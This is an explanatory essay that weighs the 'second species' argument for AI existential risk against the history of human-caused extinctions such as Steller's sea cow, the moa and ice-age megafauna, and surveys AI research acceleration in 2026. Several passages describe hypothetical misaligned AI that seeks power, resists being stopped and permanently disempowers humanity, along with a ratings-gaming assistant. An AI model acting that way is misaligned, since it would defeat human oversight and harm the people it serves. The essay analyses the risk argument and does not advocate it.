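# Could Advanced AI End Humanity? The Comparison with Species That Humans Drove Extinct

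## What would count as an existential threat from AI?

An existential threat from AI is a danger that AI systems will cause human extinction or drastically and permanently damage humanity's prospects. Many people who fear this point to what happened to other species. Humans became far more capable than other animals and took control of the planet, and many of those animals died out or now survive only because people allow it. An AI more capable than humans might gain the same control over them. This argument can lead to several conclusions, and writers often shift between them.

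The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses fellow philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. An existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe. Extinction qualifies, since it ends that potential. Because the criterion is permanent loss rather than the number of deaths, some futures in which people survive also qualify, if those people can never rebuild what they lost or never again choose their own course.

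### Four outcomes

A catastrophe with many deaths is the most familiar outcome people have in mind. Suppose a criminal group uses an AI system to design a virus that kills fifty million people. By common estimates, the influenza pandemic of 1918 killed about that many when fewer than two billion people were alive, and the world's population and institutions recovered. An event on this scale would be among the worst in history, but it would not be existential.

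Disempowerment is a lasting loss of human control over the future, and people may survive it. AI systems might come to run companies, armies and government ministries. Everyone could have food and housing, but no vote, strike or order would change what the systems do, and nobody could switch them off. Gorillas in a protected forest are in a somewhat similar position, because they can feed and breed there but humans decide whether the forest stays.

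A collapse of civilisation would also count as existential, but only if humanity could never rebuild. For example, an attack by AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) might shut down power grids and payment systems on every continent for years. Food would stop reaching the cities, states would dissolve and the survivors would live by subsistence farming. If their descendants rebuilt within a few centuries, the collapse would have been a terrible setback but not an existential catastrophe.

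Extinction means no humans are left. For example, an industry run by machines might spread over the world's farmland until the last people starve.

Evidence for one of these outcomes is weak evidence for the next. A disaster that killed 99 per cent of eight billion people would leave about 80 million alive, so anyone who predicts extinction rather than mass death has to explain why even remote and well-prepared people would die. Anyone who argues that disempowerment would lead to extinction has to explain why AI systems in full control would kill people or let them die. Collapse does not necessarily lead to disempowerment, because data centres need electricity and a collapse deep enough to end industrial society might also end the AI. Extinction could also happen without mass killing if births stayed below deaths for long enough.

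Carlsmith separates several of these steps in an argument with six premises, each conditional on those before it. The fourth is that some AI systems will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, for example more than a trillion dollars' worth. The fifth is that this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. A reader could accept the fourth premise without accepting the fifth, expecting governments to react to the damage. The sixth is that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith does not mention extinction in any of the premises. The sixth premise is partly a value judgement: he objects to humans losing power to systems that have escaped control, but does not assume that humans should always keep power.

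Public statements are usually less careful. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. It defines one, the "extinction doctrine", as the expectation that humanity will lose control of AI and then face extinction or permanent disempowerment, so a person in that camp may expect everyone to live. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board who was speaking for himself, sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. Neither event would be existential unless the damage proved permanent. In the same article, Ajeya Cotra, of the research nonprofit METR, expects that AI systems that have improved themselves for long enough could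 "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". Her forecast does not cover what those systems would do with humans after winning.

### AGI, superintelligence and misaligned AI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no agreed definition. Amadori and colleagues use the term for AI that can automate most of the tasks humans perform. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, uses a less demanding definition, an AI that matches most human experts at most of the intellectual work a person can do on a computer. He points out that this excludes physical work and dealing with other people, which make up much of most jobs.

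A superintelligence is an AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. Carlsmith's argument applies even to systems short of superintelligence, as long as they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power (such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain by holding power over people.

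An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend, even without malice. Most misalignment would be a nuisance, such as a shopping assistant that steers customers towards whatever raises its ratings. The existential worry is about very capable systems with unintended goals. Carlsmith contrasts this with an industrial accident such as radioactive contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread or to defeat the people cleaning it up. A capable planning system with the wrong goals might work against every attempt to stop it.

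People can also do great harm with an AI that does exactly what they want. Amadori and colleagues describe a school of thought, the "dominance doctrine", whose adherents expect the first state or company with a superintelligence to keep it under control and use it to disarm all rivals. The virus in the example above is also a case of such misuse. Solving misalignment would not prevent misuse, and may make it worse, since a perfectly obedient system is a better weapon than an unreliable one. Misuse could also be existential. If a small group used obedient AI to set up a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overturn, nearly everyone's prospects would be gone for good, even though some humans would still be in control. The comparison with other species applies mainly to misaligned AI, in which the machine is the rival, because humans did not drive other animals extinct on the orders of a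 third species.

### How far AI had come by late 2026

The argument from other species is about AI systems more capable than those of late 2026, which were superhuman in some fields and worse than a competent employee in others. Mollick used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and wrote in November that it was "almost" AGI by his computer-only definition, but that it had important gaps, which were becoming harder to describe.

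The most striking results were in mathematics. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) recounts that on 8 September OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that carry a million-dollar prize. As many as 10,000 agents had reportedly worked on it together. In November a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have used Claude, the company's AI, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. *AI #196*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Klainerman accepts that many of the year's AI-generated results are correct but denies that they mean superintelligence is near. He argues that present systems improve at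 objectives that people set for them, and that nobody has described an objective whose pursuit would have led to calculus or general relativity. He expects major improvements in AI itself to depend on human ideas for the foreseeable future.

The dispute centres on whether AI can improve AI. If AI systems sped up the making of better AI systems, and those did the same in turn (researchers call this recursive self-improvement), superintelligence could arrive much sooner than past progress would suggest. METR sent four researchers to Anthropic for eleven weeks to look for signs of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, reports that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). thezvi quotes the key figures at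 length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thought that AI help with research probably caused most of the current acceleration, mainly by assisting staff and to a lesser degree by working alone. It saw no significant bottleneck for the next twelve months, though it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the project.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The index also covers well-specified tasks, on which AI does best. The cause of the acceleration is disputed too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who say that growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause.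 The result of a pilot experiment is in the same direction as METR's larger estimate. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, with the help of either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others reached in eight. The experiment compares two models on a single task, so its result does not carry over directly to a whole laboratory.

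OpenAI published fuller data in November that showed more modest results. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimates that the share of research tasks its agents completed on their own rose between March and October from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that take humans two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks that take four to eight hours. The success rate depended heavily on the kind of work, and was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI still called humans "central to AI development". Mother Jones reports that, on a measure similar to METR's, the company found only a small increase in the pace at which its models were improving. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi notes that OpenAI nonetheless classed its new GPT-6.2 Astra as its first publicly released model to meet its own "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

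Much of the disagreement about timing stems from a single chart, on which METR plots the "time horizons" of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate, usually 50 or 80 per cent. Time horizons have doubled every few months for years. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains on the chart.

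Naam raises the more basic objection that agents are less reliable on real work than on METR's tasks. Claude Mythos Preview reached a horizon of four hours at 80 per cent success on METR's tasks in early 2026. He calculates from data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's requests that agents reach 80 per cent only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after a correction in the AI's favour, and nine minutes at Google. This is compatible with OpenAI's own percentages, because an agent that finishes a third of day-long jobs may still fail one short job in five. A laboratory that wants agents to work without people needs that reliability on short jobs more than occasional success on long ones.

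METR has since moved towards messier work itself, using longer and more open-ended tasks in an update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research organisation Epoch AI tried models on its employees' regular duties, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models averaged 65 per cent in October. In a later round, none of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, as Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and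 GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Models lagged further behind on physical work. In a test of 25 November, nine models steering a simulated humanoid robot put five dishes in the rack in 90 attempts and no laundry in the washing machine, Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*.

Forecasts from this evidence differ widely. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that the company could plausibly come close to fully automating its research by the end of 2027. Naam thinks the gap between such projections and real work is growing every month. Cotra and Naam disagree about nearly everything else here, but both want the companies to publish far more of what they know.

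## How does the argument from other species run?

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo gave the name "second species argument" to the claim that AI systems that surpassed humans would control them as humans control other animals, but the idea is much older.

### A history of the idea

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, applied Darwin's new theory to machines in *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter to a Christchurch newspaper. He suggested that people were building their own successor as ruler of the earth. The letter is partly a joke, but it seriously argues that machines were improving far faster than animals evolve. People also kept making machines better at regulating themselves, which Butler thought would do for machines what intellect had done for humans. He expected humans to become to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man", not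 to go extinct. They would probably live better than before, because the machines would need people to build, feed and repair them. He still urged his readers to destroy every machine at once, and said that if they found this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, took up the theme in two BBC radio talks in 1951. He said that a machine that could think might think better than people do, and that even if people kept it under control by cutting the power at the right moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". The computer scientist Stuart Russell later quoted this passage in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) to answer colleagues who thought an off switch was protection enough. Turing compared the danger to being overtaken by pigs or rats, which worries nobody because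 it would take millions of years. In the other talk, he said he expected machines to take control at some stage and referred his listeners to *Erewhon*, the novel Butler developed from his letter.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, added a mechanism with no counterpart among animals. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) imagined a superintelligence that would design better machines than people could, and called the recursive self-improvement that would follow an "intelligence explosion". He was hopeful about this, and his paper opens with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, explains that Good thought only better thinking could save humanity from problems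 such as the nuclear arms race. But Good also required the machine to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that people who quote him often leave out.

The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge doubted that a superintelligent machine would be docile. In *The coming technological singularity* (1993), he wrote that it would no more be our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. Burden (2023) recounts in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* that Vinge also named human extinction as a possible result.

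The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the comparison with apes familiar in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that the fate of humans would likewise depend on a superintelligence. The book opens with a fable about sparrows who want an owl to help them build nests and keep watch for the cat. One sparrow asks whether they should first learn how to tame an owl. The others reply that finding an owl's egg will be hard enough, and fly off to look for one. Bostrom leaves the story unfinished. The sparrows' position is closer than the gorillas' to that of people who build AI, because the sparrows fetch the stronger animal on purpose and could still decide against it, whereas gorillas had no part in the evolution of humans. The Economist's review of the book, which Russell quotes, already referred to "introducing a second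 intelligent species onto Earth".

In 2015, Bostrom returned to the question of whether humans could switch off an AI. "Why haven't the chimpanzees flicked the off switch to humanity, or the Neanderthals?" he asked, miming choking to show that humans have one. Both had good reasons to use it. He answered that humans foresee threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would be much better at this. The passage is included in *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, an entry in the research group AI Impacts' catalogue of arguments about AI.

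Russell coined the name "gorilla problem" in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* for the question of "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines. He thinks people may be able to solve the problem if engineers stop building machines that pursue a fixed objective. Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) turned the worry into an argument with explicit premises. Ngo wrote that humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth and lose the ability to create a worthwhile future.

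Carlsmith, who set out the six-premise argument, also wrote the shortest version. His *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024) gives one premise, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and concludes, "That's scary." Sometimes he says only that "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans."

People who accept the comparison have drawn different practical lessons from it. Butler wanted to destroy the machines, while Russell wants to redesign them. AI Impacts also quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who expected conflict between any two species that both want to be dominant and concluded that merging with the machines was probably "our best-case scenario".

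### The premises

AI Impacts moves straight from humans' record with other species to the prediction that a more capable "species" would displace humans, and adds that the future would then lose most of its value. Ngo says less about other animals and more about what the AI would have to be like. Combining the two arguments gives six premises.

| | Premise | Does the comparison with other species support it? |
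|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humans control other species mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities. | This is the comparison's own starting point, and it needs evidence from biology and history. |
| 2 | People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans. | No. |
| 3 | Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals. | Hardly. Humans are such agents, but they did not come out of a training process designed by another species. |
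| 4 | Their goals will conflict with human goals. | Hardly. Humans and animals often want the same land, but an AI's goals depend on how people make it. |
| 5 | Such AIs will gain control of humanity's future. | Yes, if humans really do owe their control to intelligence. |
| 6 | A future under their control will have lost most of its value. | Partly. Many animals fare badly under human control, but the premise is also a judgement about what matters. |

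Whether people will build a superintelligence depends on the progress of AI research, and no fact about gorillas can show that they will. The claims about AIs' goals depend on how machine learning works, and Ngo defends them on that basis. He expects AIs to become agents because many kinds of training reward the pursuit of goals, and he thinks goals learned on small tasks will sometimes extend to larger ones. He expects those goals to conflict with ours because human wishes are complex and existing tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate.

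Ngo also doubts these two premises most. He is most confident that AIs much more intelligent than humans will exist, and next most confident that such AIs would gain control if they were misaligned agents. He is less sure that their goals would be misaligned, and least sure that they would be agents with large-scale goals at all. Each judgement assumes that the earlier premises in the argument hold. The comparison with other species therefore supports a premise he already finds fairly secure, but gives little support to the two he doubts most.

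Ngo concedes that his case about goals may rely too much on treating AI like a person. He writes that humans needed a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as intelligence to succeed. Evolution gave them that drive long before they had farms or guns, and other animals have it too. An AI's aims come from its training, so anyone who argues from the human record has to explain separately why an AI would want to survive or expand. The usual explanation is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals all give an agent reasons to survive and expand.

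Even the step to control depends, according to Ngo, on how fast AI develops, how well people can see what the systems are doing, how tightly they restrict the systems in use, and how well governments and companies cooperate. Gorillas had none of these protections, since they could not inspect early humans, test them in confinement or agree to delay their arrival.

### What the comparison could prove

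AI Impacts links its claim about humans to its prediction about AI with the word "therefore", so readers may take the argument as a deduction, in which true premises guarantee the conclusion. A deduction here would depend on a general law that the species with the greatest cognitive abilities always controls the others. If that law held and AI were such a species, humans would be certain to lose control.

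The claim that more intelligent species dominate less intelligent ones is false as a general law. AI Impacts itself points out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not seem to dominate them. A defender could limit the law to gaps in intelligence as wide as the one between humans and other animals, but humans would then be its only known example. The law also has to specify which abilities count, since AI Impacts notes that a calculator is better than any person at arithmetic but does not dominate anyone.

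Russell dismisses the calculator example but answers a more careful version of the objection. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, yet they survive only because humans allow it. A species can therefore remain better at some things and still lose control. Ngo avoids this problem by comparing humans and AIs only on "the types of tasks by which we maintain and exert that control".

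With that repair, the argument still needs three more premises to be valid: that AI will surpass humans at those particular tasks, that it will use the advantage to take control, and that people will not prevent this by design or precaution. Nearly all the dispute is now about these premises. The comparison with other species provides some evidence that prevention would be difficult, but none for the first two premises.

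A weaker version of the argument is an inference from past cases: more capable species have taken control before, so an AI more capable than humans probably would too. The strength of this inference depends on how many cases there are and how closely they resemble the new one. Humans have driven many species extinct, but because one species caused all of these extinctions, they are only weak evidence about what other capable newcomers would do. The human record is close to a single case of what happens when a far more capable newcomer meets the species already present.

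A single case can add only a little evidence, as Laplace's rule of succession shows. The rule assumes no prior knowledge of how often something happens. After *s* successes in *n* trials, it gives the next trial a probability of success of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is one half before any trials and two thirds after one success in one trial. Two thirds is not a sensible estimate of the probability that AI takes control, because the rule leaves out everything else people know about AI. The rule also assumes that the next trial is of the same kind as the last. The inference from past cases needs the same assumption, which here means that AI resembles humans in whatever made humans dominant and doesn't differ in some way that cancels the effect.

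The argument also assumes that its examples are chosen fairly. Butler compared future humans to horses and dogs, Bostrom compared them to gorillas, and Russell adds the species that humans wiped out. Rats, which live in human cities despite constant efforts to kill them, appear in none of these comparisons. Carlsmith objects that talk of AI as a second species draws on stories of conflict and leaves out other relations between species. He describes a filmmaker, Craig Foster, who befriended an octopus off South Africa and visited it for most of its short life. He also describes Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska, filming and petting them, until one killed and ate him and his girlfriend. These two anecdotes show how much the choice of example affects the conclusion, though they can't settle what AI would do.

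The history of humans and other species best supports the claim that a species can lose control of its fate. Gorillas are stronger than humans, and their ancestors lived in Africa's forests before humans existed, yet people now decide whether those forests stand. Strength and an early start therefore do not guarantee a species control over its future. Being able to kill individual rivals does not guarantee it either, since humans are easy to kill one at a time and no other animal has managed to stop them. The rival also does not need to be hostile, since loggers who clear a forest usually have nothing against the apes in it.

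Applying this argument to AI requires the further premise that nothing about machines rules out what happened among living things. Birds proved that something heavier than air can fly, but engineers still had to find out whether they could build an aircraft. Similarly, humans prove that a general and very capable intelligence can exist and take control from others, but not that a machine can do the same. Even if a machine takeover were proven possible, its probability could be one in two or one in a million. The human example does refute the claim that the more capable party can never take over. Russell complains that sceptics have not explained why superintelligent AI would necessarily stay under human control. That is a fair complaint against people who call the danger impossible, but not against those who merely think it unlikely, because they don't claim that AI would necessarily stay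 under control.

### Why Carlsmith uses an argument he calls weak

Carlsmith calls his species argument "very far from airtight logic", and in the same passage says he often uses it when he has only two sentences to explain the risk. These statements are consistent, since he describes the argument as an intuition pump, an example that prompts an intuitive judgement without proving it. He concludes that a second advanced species would be frightening, and fear can be reasonable when a disaster is merely possible but would do enormous harm. A patient with a suspicious lump has good reason to worry and see a doctor, even though most such lumps are harmless. To show that a catastrophe is likely enough to matter, Carlsmith uses his six-premise argument instead.

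He also points out a weakness in the short version. People sometimes compare AI to aliens on their way to Earth, but he remarks that "we get to build the aliens in question". If he has time for another sentence, he may add that people would be unable to stop superintelligent AIs whose goals conflicted with theirs. This makes the assumed conflict of goals an explicit condition, which a listener can question.

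Ngo similarly distinguishes how likely the second species argument is to be correct from how seriously people should take it. He borrows an example from Russell in which a message from space announces that aliens will land within the next century. People might doubt that the message was genuine or that the aliens were hostile, but they should still put great effort into preparing. Ngo warns, however, against claiming that AI safety would remain a major priority even if the probability of catastrophe were much less than one per cent. He thinks a figure that low would probably mean that the field's basic concepts were confused and needed repair before anyone could usefully work on the danger.

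The comparison with other species can mislead by prompting intuitions that do not apply to AI. People who hear "species" may picture hunger, territory and the urge to breed, but AI systems need not have any of these. The comparison is a good reason to start investigating the risk, but someone who has heard only the two-sentence version of the argument has no basis for estimating the probability that AI will end humanity.

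### From lost control to extinction

None of these modern versions concludes that humans would die out, so someone could accept them all and still expect people to be alive in a thousand years. Ngo's version ends with AIs in control of humanity's future, Russell's gorilla problem concerns human supremacy and autonomy, and the AI Impacts version ends with a future that has lost most of its value.

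Animals that fell under human control have fared very differently. The dodo is extinct, while mountain gorillas survive in small numbers in protected parks. Chickens are more numerous than any wild bird but have no say in what happens to them. All three lost control over their future, so that loss cannot explain why only the dodo died out.

The step from disempowerment to extinction therefore needs its own probability and a separate argument, including grounds for thinking that the AI would have no strong reason to keep some people alive. If someone thinks AI takeover has a probability of 20 per cent and that a quarter of takeovers would end in extinction, their probability of extinction by this route is 5 per cent. The comparison with other species mainly bears on the probability of takeover.

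Butler thought humans would survive and be treated kindly because machines would need their help to reproduce and maintain themselves. But he also saw that this dependence might end if machines developed reproductive organs of their own, and he noted that factories were already using machinery to make machinery. Butler used the horse as an example, and in rich countries the number of horses fell steeply after tractors and cars took over their work, though people kept some for sport and company. An AI that could run its own mines, power stations and chip factories would not need human labour. Butler's reason to expect kindness would no longer apply, and human survival would depend on whether the AI had any other reason to leave people the land and food they live on.

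## How have humans driven other species extinct?

Humans have driven species extinct by killing them faster than they could breed, taking their habitat, introducing predators and diseases, and removing their food. In most cases nobody wanted the species gone. These extinctions are the evidence for the comparison with AI, which assumes that the species died out mainly because humans were more capable.

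### Four ways to lose a species

A population can survive hunting indefinitely if hunters kill no more animals each year than the population would otherwise gain. Suppose a population of 10,000 large animals would grow by 3 per cent a year without hunting, and hunters kill 5 per cent of them a year. The population then shrinks by 2 per cent a year, halving in about 34 years and falling below 100 in about 230. Someone who hunted for thirty years would see numbers drop by 45 per cent, but so gradually that no year looked much worse than the one before, and the next generation would think the smaller population was normal.

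The animals in this example die out because they breed slowly. Rabbits would easily replace a loss of 5 per cent a year. The example also assumes that hunters kill the same share of the herd each year. If they killed 500 animals every year instead, the herd would be gone in 31 years. Real hunters often switch to other prey when one kind becomes scarce. This may save the scarce species, but if hunters still kill every one they meet, switching only delays extinction. Very small populations also face dangers such as inbreeding and the risk that one bad winter kills the last breeding females, so decline tends to speed up near the end.

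People can wipe out a species by destroying its habitat, without killing any of the animals directly. Artensterben's *2026* (2026), a review of the latest additions to the official list of extinct species, describes a snail that lived only in Lake Pețea, a Romanian lake fed by warm springs. People pumped out so much groundwater that the lake almost dried up in 2014. Attempts to breed the snail in captivity failed, and the last snail died in June 2016. The long-spine bream, a fish, disappeared in the early twentieth century after people drained most of the lake and wetlands where it lived in Turkey and Syria.

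Predators and diseases that people carry to new places can keep killing without further human help. Europeans brought cats and red foxes to Australia, which probably helped wipe out the brush-tailed bettong, a small marsupial, by the 1920s. According to Artensterben, Australia has lost more than 40 mammal species since European settlement, and cats and foxes are among the main causes. Frogs and other amphibians have suffered most from the chytrid fungus, which infects their skin. People have probably spread it around the world through the trade in live amphibians. In 2019 the ecologist Ben Scheele and colleagues estimated that the fungus had contributed to the decline of 501 species and that 90 of these had probably died out, though other researchers have questioned the data behind those totals.

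The fourth cause, loss of food, is the hardest to identify because people who remove a species' food often hunt the species too.

### Steller's sea cow

Steller's sea cow, a giant relative of the dugong, ate kelp. The naturalist Georg Steller described it in 1741, when a Russian expedition ran aground on the uninhabited Commander Islands in the North Pacific. Fur hunters arrived within two years, and the species was extinct by 1768.

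In *Modelling the extinction of Steller's sea cow*, Turvey and Risley used hunters' records and figures on how dugongs breed to estimate how much hunting the population could have sustained. They found that hunters had killed sea cows at more than seven times the sustainable rate and had wasted much of the meat. At that rate, the animals should have disappeared sooner than they did, so Turvey and Risley concluded that the original population must have been larger than the usual estimate of 1,500.

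Estes, Burdin and Doak (2016), in *Sea otters, kelp forests, and the extinction of Steller's sea cow*, argue that the sea cow would have died out even if nobody had killed one. Hunters had come to the Commander Islands for sea otters. They took 8,226, only 25 of them after 1753. Otters eat sea urchins, and urchins eat kelp, which was the sea cow's food. When otter numbers on two islands in the nearby Aleutians fell by about 90 per cent in the 1990s, urchins multiplied and the kelp thinned to a tenth of its former density. Estes and colleagues assumed that the same had happened on the Commander Islands by about 1750. They modelled a population of 1,500 sea cows dying at the rates recorded among starving dugongs, and found that on average one animal was left in 1768.

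Nobody recorded the state of the kelp on the Commander Islands at the time, so this collapse is inferred from what happened on other islands. Turvey and Risley think it unlikely that the loss of otters contributed to the extinction, while Estes and colleagues accept that hunting took place and may have been largely responsible. In either case, people caused the extinction without wanting it. The Natural History Museum's *Steller's sea cow* calls the species an "incidental victim" of the fur trade. That is accurate even for the sea cows that hunters ate, because the hunters had come for otter skins.

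By 1741 the sea cow had lost nearly all of its range, which once stretched from Japan to Mexico. Estes and colleagues note that sizable populations survived only where no people lived, and they blame earlier hunters rather than climate. *Steller’s sea cow genome suggests this species began going extinct* argues that the decline began long before humans reached the region, based on the low genetic diversity of the last animals. A response, *Steller’s sea cow uncertain history illustrates importance of ecological context*, notes that deep channels had always separated the sea cows of the Commander Islands from others, so isolation might explain their low diversity without any wider decline.

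### The moa of New Zealand

The moa were several species of flightless birds, some taller than a person. They disappeared within about 150 years of people first reaching New Zealand. Archaeologists have dated eggshells from cooking sites on the South Island and bones from elsewhere. According to Archaeology's *The Arrival of People Doomed New Zealand's Moa* (2014), the dates show that people were hunting moa soon after 1314, that lowland moa were gone by 1400, and that the last birds had probably died by 1425.

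A very small human population drove New Zealand's moa extinct. *An extremely low-density human population exterminated New Zealand moa* (2014), by Richard Holdaway and colleagues, uses genetic estimates of the number of Polynesian founders to conclude that no more than 2,000 people lived in New Zealand when the moa of the eastern South Island died out, or about one person per 100 square kilometres. The birds lived long and laid few eggs, and Science News' *Few humans were needed to wipe out New Zealand’s moa* adds that they had no experience of such an efficient predator. Haast's eagle, which hunted moa, may then have died out for lack of prey.

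The Māori who settled New Zealand had nothing to gain from exterminating their best source of meat. *Origin and timing of New Zealand's earliest domestic chickens* describes how hunting and forest fires removed most of the easy prey in less than two centuries, after which Māori fought more wars and built fortified villages. They also remembered the losses. *Human Perceptions of Megafaunal Extinction Events Revealed by Linguistic Analysis* finds traces of them in ancestral Māori sayings.

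### The large animals of the last 50,000 years

The same question about human responsibility arises on a far larger scale for mammoths, giant ground sloths, sabre-toothed cats and other extinct megafauna (usually defined as animals above about 44 kilograms). *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) counts 57 species of plant-eating land mammals that weighed a tonne or more, of which only 11 survived to the year 1000. Very few species of small animals, plants or sea creatures died out in the same period.

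Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014), in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, compared the two main proposed causes, humans and climate change, across the world. They listed 177 mammal species of at least 10 kilograms that had died out, either everywhere or on a whole continent, between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. For each of 229 countries and similar regions, they calculated what share of its large mammal species had disappeared, then tested whether this share was correlated with the severity of climate change or with the history of human settlement.

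| Region | Which humans came first | Large mammal species lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | Humans evolved there | 18 | At most 13 per cent in any country south of the Sahara |
| Europe and Asia | Earlier human species over most of the area | 19 in Europe, 38 in Asia | Very uneven |
| Australasia | *Homo sapiens* | 26 | High across Australia |
| North and South America | *Homo sapiens* | 43 in the north, 62 in the south | Above 30 per cent almost everywhere, 78 per cent in Uruguay |

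Settlement history alone explained 64 per cent of the variation between regions, and climate alone explained 20 per cent. Together they explained only slightly more than settlement history did. Climate had a detectable effect only in Europe and Asia, and Sandom and colleagues suggest that even this effect may have been due to people, because cold had kept earlier humans out of the far north, leaving its animals unprepared for *Homo sapiens*.

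A weakness of this design is that it sorts settlement history into three broad categories that largely follow the continents, so any other difference between Africa, Eurasia and the rest of the world could produce part of the same pattern. The dates of the extinctions help to rule this out. According to Svenning and colleagues, most losses in Australia and New Guinea fell between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago, while those in the Americas began 20,000 to 15,000 years ago. Madagascar lost its large animals about 1,000 years ago and New Zealand about 600. No single change of climate can explain dates so far apart, but in each of these places the losses came around or after the arrival of people. Earlier ice ages were at least as severe and caused no comparable loss of large animals.

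Genetic evidence from living animals is consistent with this. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* (Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues, 2023) used the genomes of 139 surviving species to estimate their past population sizes. More than 90 per cent had declined sharply, starting between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, and the heaviest species had declined most. Human expansion explained the declines better than climate did. The ecologist Jens-Christian Svenning is an author of all three works, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent teams would be.

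### The case for climate

The best case for blaming climate change comes from North America, where many large animals disappeared while people were arriving and the climate was changing quickly. Broughton and Weitzel (2018), in *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*, reasoned that if hunting was to blame, animal numbers should have fallen as human numbers rose. They estimated both from the number of radiocarbon dates for each period, assuming that larger populations leave more datable remains. Three extinctions appeared to be linked to hunting, but five others fitted climate change better.

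In *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021) applied a different statistical method to the same data, because the usual one does not separate real changes in population from uncertainty in the dates. They found no relationship between human and animal numbers, but a significant one between animal numbers and climate. Critics objected that nobody has an accurate measure of population for the years that matter, roughly 15,000 to 11,700 years ago. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2022) stood by their result in a reply.

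The result is weaker evidence against hunting than it appears. If 2,000 people could exterminate the moa, hunters in North America might have done the same without becoming numerous enough to leave a trace in the radiocarbon record. Species that never die out also rise and fall in number with the climate. Other evidence suggests that the animals were not short of food. Spores of fungi that grow on dung became scarce in parts of North America 14,000 to 13,000 years ago, before the sudden cold spell often blamed for the extinctions. Mastodons, relatives of elephants, matured at younger ages during their last thousand years, which is typical of well-fed animals.

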